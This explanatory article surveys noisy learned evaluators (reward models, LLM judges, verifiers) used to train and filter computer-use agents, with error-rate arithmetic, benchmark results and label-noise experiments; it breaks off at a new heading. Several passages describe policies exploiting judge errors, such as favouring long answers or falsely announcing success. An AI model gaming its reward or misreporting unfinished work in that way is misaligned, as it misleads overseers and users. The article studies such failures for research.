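# Noisy learned evaluators and how training and inference can cope with them

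## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean for one to be noisy?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that judges the work of another model. It takes a task and an attempt at it, and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. Developers use these outputs to train models, choose among several answers and decide whether to retry a task. Evaluators make mistakes, which carry over into each of these uses.

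The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In this family of methods, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that received higher rewards. The reward can come from people, a program such as a test suite, or another model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop: the policy writes responses or acts in an environment, a reward function scores the results, an algorithm updates the policy, and the updated policy produces the next batch. A scoring error therefore changes the policy, which changes the outputs the evaluator scores next.

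A simple program can score a task that has a short, known answer. Computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop software by clicking and typing, rarely have such tasks. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a user who asks for the cost of their latest cancelled order. The agent has to open the profile page, find the list of orders, pick out the most recent cancelled one and report its total. A programmer could write a check for this request, but the next request would need another. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that hand-written checks cover only a small set of curated tasks. The full record of an attempt, with its observations, actions and final state, is called a trajectory. Hand-written checks do not work on old trajectories, because no live environment remains to inspect. Human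 annotators cannot keep up with the volume either, so models do much of the judging.

### Kinds of evaluator

An evaluator maps a context and a candidate to a score. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to robots, where the candidate can be anything from a short burst of movement to an entire policy. Four kinds of evaluator recur in work on language models and agents. Developers usually build all four on a pretrained language or vision-language model, called the evaluator's backbone.

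A reward model trained on comparisons learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, together with a note of which one a person preferred. The most common form, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output y a score s(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(y₁) − s(y₂)))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as the standard reward model. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a high score means that an attempt is better than the alternatives, not necessarily that it succeeded. Anyone who wants a pass/fail verdict from such a model has to choose a threshold.

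A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives its evaluation task in words. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a small one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is given a question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and must reply YES or NO. Judges of computer-use agents usually have no correct answer to compare with. Pan and colleagues give GPT-4V, a model that reads both images and text, the user's instruction, the agent's actions and what appeared on the screen, and ask it to reason in writing before giving a verdict. They also try having one model describe the screen in words and a text-only model judge from the description. This design costs less to run and is easier to inspect, but the judge has no access to details that the description omits.

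A pass/fail verifier is trained on attempts already labeled as passes or failures. Sun and colleagues trained two such verifiers for computer use, called OS-Shepherd, on roughly 100,000 trajectory judgments with written reasons. They produced these labels without new human annotation. A label that a model produces in this way, without confirmation from a person or a trusted check, is called a pseudo-label.

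A step-level scorer, or process reward model, scores each step of an attempt. In Pan and colleagues' version, an action scores 1 if it completes the task, zero or more if it makes progress, and below zero if it contributes nothing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) stresses that finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning and judging the final answer are different abilities. An evaluator that does one well therefore may not do the other well.

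### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

In this literature, noise means error, either in the examples used to train the evaluator (label noise) or in the judgments the trained evaluator gives to the policy (verdict noise).

People and programs both produce label noise. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a web task that asked the agent to find the item whose image was a desktop screenshot. The agent chose an item with a mobile phone screenshot, and the human annotators marked the attempt a success. Scripts tend to err because they are rigid. In a desktop task from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", and the test script failed the finished task because that name wasn't on its list of acceptable names. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine agent failures, good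 work that the checker rejected, and broken tasks that no agent could have completed, for example because the specification was infeasible or the environment blocked it. The raw records label all three "fail", so an evaluator trained on them can't learn the difference from the labels. In mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step judgments on mathematical solutions, are wrong.

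Training fits the evaluator to its labels, including their errors. If annotators often pass near misses, the evaluator learns to pass the near misses that the policy produces. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) states that label noise induces reward noise. But verdicts can be more or less noisy than the labels. Random labelling mistakes can partly cancel over many examples, which leaves the verdicts cleaner than the labels. An evaluator trained on perfect labels will still misjudge some applications and page layouts that were not in its training examples. A prompted judge that has never seen a task-specific label also has verdict noise.

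Both notions assume a true result, which someone has to define. Sun and colleagues count even a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment. In mathematics, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the designer wanted right answers, but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi make this choice explicit. Error rates from two works are comparable only if both define the true result in the same way.

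### Measuring the errors

A false positive is a failed attempt that the evaluator passes. A false negative is a successful attempt that it fails. The corresponding rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) spells out:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of attempts that truly failed.
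- The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of false negatives divided by the number of attempts that truly succeeded.

Precision runs in the other direction. It is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, so its denominator is everything the evaluator accepted. Youden's J, which Rad and colleagues trace to a statistical paper of 1950, combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

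J is the chance that a successful attempt passes (1 − FNR) minus the chance that a failed attempt passes. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdict carries no information, and negative for a judge that is more likely to pass a failed attempt than a successful one.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 15% of 1,000 attempts, close to the rate of the web agent that Pan and colleagues worked with in 2024. The judge's FPR and FNR are both 0.2.

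| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Judge fails it | 30 | 680 | 710 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The judge gives the right verdict on 800 attempts, so its accuracy is 80%, and its J is 0.6. Of the 290 attempts it accepts, only 120 succeeded, a precision of 41%. Precision is low because failures outnumber successes by more than five to one, so the judge accepts more failures than successes even though it accepts only a fifth of the failures and four fifths of the successes.

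Accuracy is a poor guide here. A judge that rejected every attempt would be 85% accurate, better than the judge in the table, but its J would be 0 and it would provide no training signal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that developers directly measure how often a verifier accepts wrong work, since a respectable overall accuracy can hide a high rate of these errors.

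Precision also depends on the policy. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

precision = s(1 − FNR) / (s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR).

When s is one half, the same judge has a precision of 80%. A judge can therefore look untrustworthy with a weak agent and reliable with a strong one, even if its error rates don't change.

J can also mislead, because it weighs the two error rates equally. Suppose two judges, each with a J of 0.6, grade the 1,000 attempts above. The first has an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1. It is 73% accurate, and 35% of the attempts it passes are correct. The second has the rates swapped. It is 87% accurate, and 55% of the attempts it passes are correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that swapping the two rates leaves accuracy unchanged only when half of the attempts succeed.

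### Random, systematic and persistent errors

Two judges with identical error rates can still have very different effects, depending on which attempts they get wrong.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as random when it is independent of the task and the output, given the true result. For example, a grader might determine every result correctly but randomly misreport one verdict in five. Such errors mostly slow learning down. The policy cannot influence them, so the FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training. Some real checks come close to this, such as a test suite that sometimes times out because the machine is overloaded.

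Systematic errors depend on features of the task or the output, as when a judge favours long answers. On a fixed batch of attempts, this judge might show the same error rates as the coin-tossing grader. But when it supplies the reward, training reinforces writing at length, and the FPR rises even though the judge has not changed. Egashira and colleagues give other triggers, including a particular keyword and a numerical answer that is close but wrong. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Such errors can stall or reverse training.

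A persistent error recurs every time the evaluator checks the same output. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small program that should return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorts the elements but then converts them to a set, a data type that does not keep order. Its output happens to be correct on the few inputs in the original test suite, so the suite passes this wrong program on every run. Test suites that serve as rewards have many such gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts them with the coin-flip model, in which errors are redrawn on each attempt and average out, whereas a persistent false positive rewards the same wrong program on the same task every time.

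Persistent errors are systematic, since they depend on the task and the output, but they can be much narrower than a bias toward long answers. The faulty set conversion can be exploited on only one task, while extra length works on every task. Repeating the evaluation reveals little about these errors when a prompted judge always picks its most probable reply, as the YES/NO judge above does, because it gives almost the same verdict each time it sees the same answer. Even an error with a random origin can become persistent. If a typist accidentally enters a wrong answer in an answer key, the affected question is random, but every later check against that key will reject the right answer to it.

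### What the verdicts are for

In reinforcement learning the verdict is the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes it from an automatic check of each output, and a learned evaluator can stand in for the check. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt, the evaluator gives output i a reward rᵢ, usually 0 or 1, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

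Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε).

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one output in a group of eight is correct and the evaluator passes only that one, its advantage is about 2.65. If the evaluator also passes a wrong output, both have an advantage of about 1.73, so the update reinforces the wrong output as much as the correct one, and reinforces the correct one less than before. When all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

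Filtered behaviour cloning is simpler. The policy attempts many tasks, the evaluator discards the attempts it marks as failures, and the developer fine-tunes the policy to imitate the rest. With the judge from the table, the developer would train the policy on 290 attempts, 170 of them failures. A false negative removes one good example, which more sampling can replace, but a false positive trains the policy to repeat a failed attempt. In a single round, the attempts already exist when the evaluator scores them. Wan and colleagues distinguish this from a training reward, where the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well. A small region of wrong scores can ruin a reward, but in a fixed collection it affects only the attempts that fall in that region.

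Best-of-N samples N outputs for one task and returns the one with the highest score, or one that the evaluator accepts, without changing the policy. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) builds an evaluator for this purpose that searches for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. If each sample has a 15% chance of success and the judge in the table makes random errors, an output that the judge accepts has a 41% chance of being right. This is much better than a single sample, but most accepted outputs are still wrong.

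An evaluator can decide whether an agent retries a task. In Reflexion, the method that Pan and colleagues adopt, the agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the result. If the verdict is failure, the agent writes down what went wrong and tries again. A false positive ends this process with the task undone, while a false negative makes the agent repeat a task it has already finished, which on a live website may mean placing a second order. Repeating the check rather than the attempt causes a different problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a pipeline which repeats an unreliable check until it passes, without recording the tries, is in effect running best-of-N on the noise, so a growing share of the work it accepts has passed by luck.

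## Can an imperfect evaluator still improve a computer-use agent?

An evaluator that is wrong about one attempt in five can still improve an agent. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2024 by letting a web agent retry tasks that a judge marked as failures, and by fine-tuning phone agents on actions that a judge approved. The judges used no hand-written checks or expert demonstrations. Both experiments started from weak agents and used judges that would now also count as weak, which left open how well the result applies to stronger agents and judges.

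### The evaluators of 2024

The end-to-end judge was GPT-4V. The caption-then-reason judges were GPT-4 and the open-weight Mixtral, both of which read another model's description of the screenshot. Open models of the time described screens poorly, so the team fine-tuned one, Qwen-VL-chat, on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions that GPT-4V had drafted and people had checked. They did not give this captioner the user's instruction, because doing so made it more likely to describe things the task called for but the screen did not show. In most experiments the judges received only the final screen and the list of actions. Adding earlier screens had not improved accuracy in preliminary tests.

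The team compared the verdicts on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, with the hand-written test for each task. For Android, it compared them with people's judgments of attempts at 120 tasks from Android in the Wild, a large collection of recorded phone use. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched.

| Evaluator | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, end to end | 80.6% | 90.6% |
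| Captions + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captions + Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, end to end (baseline) | 68.0% | 70.2% |

The agent succeeded on only about 15% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have scored higher in that column than any judge in the table. The improvement experiments are therefore better evidence that the judges were useful.

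The Android comparison also exposed problems with the usual way of scoring agents on this dataset, which was to measure how often they predicted the next action in a human demonstration. This score put a nearly useless agent ahead of a better one, while the three main automatic judges ranked the agents in the same order as the human judges did. When Pan and colleagues checked a sample of the demonstrations, about 36% had failed because people had stopped early, done the wrong task or got a detail wrong. A developer who trains an agent to imitate such demonstrations without filtering them is therefore also training it on the failures.

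### Retries and filtered training

In the retry experiment, Pan and colleagues applied up to three rounds of Reflexion to a GPT-4 agent that solved 15.6% of WebArena tasks unaided. An evaluator that used captions with Mixtral raised the success rate to about 18%, a relative gain of 16%. A GPT-4V evaluator raised it to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%.

For filtered behaviour cloning, the team had CogAgent, an agent trained mostly on websites and Android, make 737 attempts at 80 iPhone tasks. The captions-with-Mixtral judge rated every step, and the team fine-tuned CogAgent on the steps rated as progress or completion. Filtering steps instead of whole attempts can keep good steps from failed attempts. People who checked 50 of the step ratings agreed with 43. A larger experiment on Android used 560 training tasks and another agent, Auto-UI. Both experiments included a self-training control,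 in which the agent learned from all of its own attempts without a filter.

| Tasks solved | Original agent | Unfiltered self-training | Filtered behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS, 52 test tasks | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Android, 96 test tasks | 15 | 18.9 | 26.0 |

The relative gains over the original agents are 75% on iOS and 73% on Android, but self-training alone produced half of the iOS gain and about a third of the Android gain. Filtering with the judge added three tasks on iOS, a difference that could easily be chance. The Android result is firmer because filtering added seven tasks, and the figures are averages over three training runs that varied by about one task.

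### Which errors cost more

In the retry experiment, false negatives reduced performance more than false positives did. Pan and colleagues report from a preliminary study that when the judge rejected a successful attempt, the agent nearly always failed on the next try. A false positive only deprives the agent of a chance to retry a task it had already failed.

Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge from the earlier table, with both error rates at 0.2, rejects 30 successes and passes 170 failures. Suppose that a retry completes one failed task in ten, and that a retry of a finished task always fails. The 30 false negatives then lose 30 completed tasks, while the 170 false positives miss only 17. One round of retries still raises the total from 150 to 188, because the judge also sends back 680 real failures, of which 68 succeed the second time. With an agent that succeeds half the time, however,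 the same judge and retry odds would lower the total from 500 to 440, because there are more successes to lose and fewer failures to fix. A judge that helps a weak agent can therefore hurt a stronger one, although the stronger agent would probably repeat its successes more often than assumed here.

When verdicts select training data, false positives should instead be the more harmful error, because a discarded success can be replaced, while a failure that passes the filter stays in the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), which corrects rewards for the judge's estimated error rates, similarly argues that in reinforcement learning false positives reinforce failed behaviour, while false negatives mainly make rewards rarer and learning slower. The argument is plausible, but Pan and colleagues never varied the two error rates separately, so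 their training results show only that the filter's overall mix of errors was tolerable.

They examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge on WebArena to find out why they were wrong. Missing or misread screen content explained 10% of the errors for judges that read captions and 5% for GPT-4V. One caption, for example, gave the public transport time instead of the driving time. Faulty reasoning explained about half the errors of the GPT-4 and GPT-4V judges and 70% of the Mixtral judge's. Ambiguous tasks or success criteria explained 30% of the errors for GPT-4 and GPT-4V and 10% for Mixtral. The team assigned each error to the earliest stage that went wrong, and Mixtral usually went wrong before ambiguity could matter, so its lower figure does not mean it handled ambiguity better. About 10% of correct verdicts also rested on incorrect reasoning.

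Pan and colleagues drew three proposals from this. The first was to make evaluators more accurate, for example through better representations of the agent's actions or stronger base models. They expected this to improve agents directly. The second was to run larger experiments and develop training and inference methods that stay robust and efficient when the supervision is noisy. The third was to use the judge's written explanation, which their experiments did not use, to teach the agent or help people oversee it.

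### What later benchmarks measured

The 2024 figures depended on one benchmark's tests and a few agents. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests the judges more broadly, using 1,302 attempts by four agents at 351 web tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the attempts for success, unintended side effects and repetitive loops. A second annotator also labelled a subset, and the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so the expert labels also contain some noise.

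None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o reading an accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and wrongly marked 17% of the successful attempts as failures. Lù and colleagues also rebuilt both of Pan and colleagues' designs using GPT-4o, a stronger model than the original ones, and measured a precision of about 68%. If a developer had used these judges to filter training data, nearly a third of the accepted attempts would have been failures.

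The same study suggests that some of the disagreements counted against Pan and colleagues' judges were probably errors in the hand-written checks. Across the benchmarks, those checks recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. When a user asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, for instance, WebArena's check accepts the bare name "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence containing it. The judges, by contrast, overestimate success. For the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, the success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 25.6% according to the checks and 50.0% according to a GPT-4o judge.

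*CUARewardBench* (2025) covers desktop software, with human labels for 272 attempts and 346 individual steps. Its best single judge, the open-weight model GLM-4.5V, reached a precision of 82.9%. Half of the attempts were successes, which raises precision for any given error rates, so this result does not mean that desktop work is easier to judge than web work. Judging steps was harder, and the same model's precision fell to 69.5%.

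The benchmark's developers then combined three judges, built from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, but the figures imply that the ensemble gave no verdict on about a third of the attempts. They consider exchanging coverage for precision worthwhile for training. However, they had not yet tried the ensemble in a training run, and they note that it might systematically discard the most valuable examples.

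By July 2026 the best judges were considerably better. OSReward, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, contains 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 models tested, at 89.7%. It accepted 11% of the failed attempts and rejected 9% of the successful ones. GPT-4o, which had led AgentRewardBench the year before, accepted 31% of the failed attempts.

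Claude Opus 4.8 had a precision of about 86% on OSReward, where 43% of the attempts succeeded. At the 2024 web agent's 15% success rate, the same error rates would give a precision of 59%. Better agents have therefore made judges more useful as filters, apart from any improvement in the judges.

The judges' usual remaining mistake is to accept an incomplete task. Wrong passes outnumber wrong fails by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one even among the strongest. Sun and colleagues trace this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own written account, so an agent that ends by announcing success often convinces the judge. Lù and colleagues had seen the same pattern. In one of their examples, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

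These errors are systematic, and two further results from OSReward support that reading. Running the same judge again on the same attempt changes 6 to 9% of its verdicts, so there is some randomness that repeated runs could average out. But a majority vote of the three best judges is only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because different models tend to misjudge the same attempts. On a subset of 284 hard cases, many of which had first divided the annotators, the best judge's accuracy was 69.7%. Marking every attempt as a failure would have been just as accurate, since 70% of them were failures. The subset deliberately concentrates deceptive cases, so this figure does not represent ordinary work, but a policy rewarded in training for convincing the judge might drift towards such cases.

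Results in live environments are similar. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that reads the recorded screens in a single pass. It passed 15% of the failed attempts on Android, 28% on a general desktop benchmark and 25% in scientific software. The paper's own verifier inspects the machine after the agent has finished, including files and databases, and may decline to decide. With undecided cases counted as failures, it passed 8%, 14% and 5% of the failed attempts, respectively. In scientific software it still missed 40% of the successes. These errors were measured against each benchmark's own script, so some of them may again be the script's.

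### Judges in current training pipelines

Training needs so many verdicts that cost limits the choice of judge. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest reinforcement learning run, with 200 updates of 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, requires 51,200 verdicts. At their prices, these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the smaller of their OS-Shepherd verifiers. Fine-tuning cut the smaller verifier's false positive rate on OSReward from 40% to 14%, but raised its false negative rate from 1% to 13%. This shift is in the right direction for selecting training data, although it could harm a retry loop.

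Some developers have trained agents on such verdicts directly. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a graphical-interface agent trained by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o as the judge for browsing tasks and a generative reward model for web operation. Rewards rose steadily, but they can also rise when a policy learns to exploit its judge's errors, so the developers inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of this. They also tested the judge on 300 attempts that people had labelled. They argue that false positives did not spoil training because a failed attempt often contains many correct steps, and rewarding those helps more than rewarding the wrong steps hurts.

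If this is right, a false positive does less damage in a long computer task than in a short question with a single answer. It would also help explain Pan and colleagues' success with step-level filtering. But this depends on which failures the judge accepts. Training on a run where the agent does nine steps correctly but fails to save the file reinforces mostly good habits, while training on a run where it only claims success does not.

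*UI-Genie* (2025) improves a phone agent and its reward model together over several rounds. On one benchmark, the resulting agent's success rate was higher than that of UI-TARS, a comparable agent, by about 5 percentage points when judged by programmed checks and about 3 points when judged by a commercial model. Because the programmed checks also showed a lead, it is less likely that the agent had simply learned to get approval from model judges. However, UI-TARS is a different agent, so the comparison does not isolate the reward model's contribution.

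The most elaborate filter is in Microsoft's Fara-1.5, a family of web agents with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, had an agent built on GPT-5.4 attempt a large number of tasks, and trained the smaller models to imitate the attempts that passed three verifiers:

- The correctness verifier depends on the site. On live websites, a model writes a rubric for the task and scores the attempt against it, and the attempt needs at least 0.8. On six simulated sites that the team built, the pipeline compares the database before and after the attempt, and a model judges whether the changes are the intended ones. For tasks that only look something up, it compares the answer with a stored one.
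- The efficiency verifier looks for loops and unnecessary actions, and the attempt needs at least 4 out of 5.
- The critical-point verifier rejects attempts in which the agent took an irreversible step, such as a purchase, without permission, or invented personal details it should have asked for.

Requiring all three makes the filter strict, but only the first verifier directly checks whether the task was done. The other two catch different faults, so the filter's false positive rate for task success is not the product of three small error rates. The efficiency check may still remove some failures that the correctness check misses, because failed attempts tend to be longer.

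The 9-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, compared with 34.1% for its predecessor, Fara-7B. On WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark, it scored 86.6%, compared with 73.5% for Fara-7B. The largest model scored 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 89.3% on WebVoyager, below the GPT-5.4 agent it imitated, which scored 83.4% and 93.4%.

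We don't know how much of this the verifiers contributed. The new generation also had a better base model, a stronger teacher and new training environments, and Awadallah and colleagues report no experiment that removes only a verifier. The teacher may matter most. If 83% of its attempts succeed, even the mediocre judge with error rates of 0.2 would select training data that is about 95% correct, compared with 41% for an agent that succeeds 15% of the time. Fara-1.5 is therefore a different test from the 2024 experiments, in which the agents learned from their own attempts and had no better model to copy.

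Models also scored the agents on all three live-web benchmarks. For one of them, WebTailBench, Awadallah and colleagues used a rubric judge from the same work as their training filter, with the same threshold of 0.8. Any behavior that this judge wrongly rewards could pass the training filter and then raise the benchmark score. However, the 9-billion-parameter model gained less on WebTailBench than on the two benchmarks with other judges, rising from 24.1% to 32.3% of tasks completed.

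## How much label noise can an evaluator absorb while it is trained?

Even expert labels contain errors, as the disagreements in AgentRewardBench showed, so an evaluator usually trains on some wrong labels. If the errors are random, it can still learn to rank outputs well, because random errors weaken the pattern in the data without reversing it. Systematic errors do more harm because the evaluator learns them too, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct them.

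### What random flips do

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two outputs' scores, or margin, equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first output. Suppose that careless labelling reverses each recorded choice with probability e, whatever the pair. The record then favours the first output in two cases: the person preferred it and the record is right, or the person preferred the other output and the record is wrong. The probability of a record in its favour is

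(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the observed probability is 0.74. The first output still wins most comparisons, but the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

The order survives because the observed probability minus one half equals (1 − 2e) times the true probability minus one half. The two differences have the same sign whenever e is below 0.5. With enough data, a model trained on the flipped labels therefore still gives the better output the higher score. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, checks only this order. The margins have no such protection, and they shrink unevenly. With 20% of labels flipped:

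| True probability | Observed probability | True margin | Observed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Label flips shrink the margins of clear preferences the most, because no observed margin can exceed ln((1 − e) / e), which is 1.39 for e = 0.2. The flipped data also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, the true margin between A and C is the sum of the other two, 4.39. After the flips, the two smaller margins add up to 2.09, but the observed margin between A and C is 1.34. No three scores can reproduce all three observed margins, so training can only fit them approximately.

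The effect of the lost margin depends on how the rewards are used. Best-of-N uses only the order of the candidates' scores. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which cancels shrinkage only if it is uniform. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

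Pass/fail labels behave similarly. Let q be the chance that an attempt of a certain kind succeeded, and suppose the labellers pass failures at rate a and fail successes at rate b. They then pass such attempts with probability a + (1 − a − b)q, where 1 − a − b is the labellers' Youden's J. Unequal error rates also move the cutoff. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, attempts with a one-in-three chance of success are labelled passes half the time. An evaluator that learns these probabilities and passes everything above one half will therefore pass some attempts that probably failed.

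### Experiments with corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured these effects on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the training pairs, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered pairs.

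Flipping 16.3% of the training labels halved the smaller model's average margin, while the larger model's margin halved at 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. A developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice that 10% of the labels were flipped. The test labels also contain errors, which makes every fall in accuracy look somewhat smaller than it is.

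It is too early to conclude that larger models tolerate more noise. If a model's margins are accurate log-odds, flipping a fraction e of the labels shrinks each margin at least by the factor 1 − 2e, so the average margin should halve at 25% flips or earlier. The 2-billion-parameter model's average had not halved by then, so its margins either were not accurate log-odds to begin with or stopped being so under noise. The two models also differ in architecture and training settings, and Wu tested no others.

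The weakened models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped, it was only 0.15 because the scores had bunched together, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Random label errors can therefore leave an evaluator with a systematic bias, which a policy can learn to exploit. As the share of flipped labels rose, however, confident correct rankings disappeared without confident wrong ones becoming more common.

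Wu also used the corrupted models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the uncorrupted model. The model trained with 50% of its labels flipped chose no better than chance. But its own scores for the chosen responses still rose as the number of candidates grew, so the failure could not be detected from those scores.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on labels from annotators who had rated each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, from much worse to much better. The model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, learned both the scores and the cutoffs between the seven levels. When the team replaced 25% of the labels with random ratings, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. With 50% replaced, it fell to 75.7%.

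These percentages overstate the flip rate. Only three of the seven possible ratings reverse a given preference, so randomly replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. A second experiment shifted labels up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference. Accuracy was still 84.6% when every label was shifted, and it was as low as 80.8% at lower rates, with no steady trend, so differences of a few points between these runs may be due to chance. The drop at 25% random replacement may be too, and on a second benchmark the model trained with that much noise did as well as the one trained on clean labels.

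### Why real label errors are harder

Both experiments spread most of their errors evenly over the data, but real error rates vary from example to example. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, call this instance-dependent noise and point out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The average error rate is then a poor guide to the error rate on a particular kind of example. Suppose that 5% of attempts fill a shopping cart without placing the order, and that annotators pass 70% of them. These mistakes affect only 3.5% of all labels, but e is 0.7 for these attempts, which is above 0.5, so the ranking reverses. An evaluator that fits the labels well will pass such attempts, even if it is trained on ten times as many labels.

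Wu found that flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal of both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model in the first case and 23% in the second. This is an extreme test, since every label in the chosen group was wrong, but the result is still worrying because people are most likely to mislabel close pairs.

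Annotators also share biases. If three people each err independently on 20% of examples, a majority vote errs on about 10%. If all three wrongly believe the agent's closing message, they make the same mistake and the vote doesn't correct it. Even one person's choices may not express a stable opinion. In another experiment by Wu, 50 online participants compared pairs of responses and then explained some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected.

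Labels for single steps have a further problem. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers often label steps with Monte Carlo rollouts. A policy continues the attempt several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right result. Under a common rule, a step counts as good if at least one continuation succeeds. The label then measures the policy's ability to reach the right result from that step, which is different from whether the step was correct.

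Suppose a step is labeled good if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds. A weak policy might succeed 20% of the time from a correct step. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.8⁸, so 17% of correct steps are labeled bad. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, 34% of wrong steps are labeled good. A stronger policy that succeeds from correct steps half the time and recovers from wrong ones 20% of the time mislabels less than 1% of correct steps but 83% of wrong ones, so its errors are almost all false positives. A step evaluator trained on one policy's rollouts can therefore be wrong about another policy, or about a later version of the same one. Developers can use the share of successful continuations as the label instead, but that share still depends on the policy. For computer-use agents, the method also requires an environment that can return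 to the same state before each continuation, which live websites rarely allow.

Human step labels do not depend on a policy in this way, but they still contain errors. By one estimate, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

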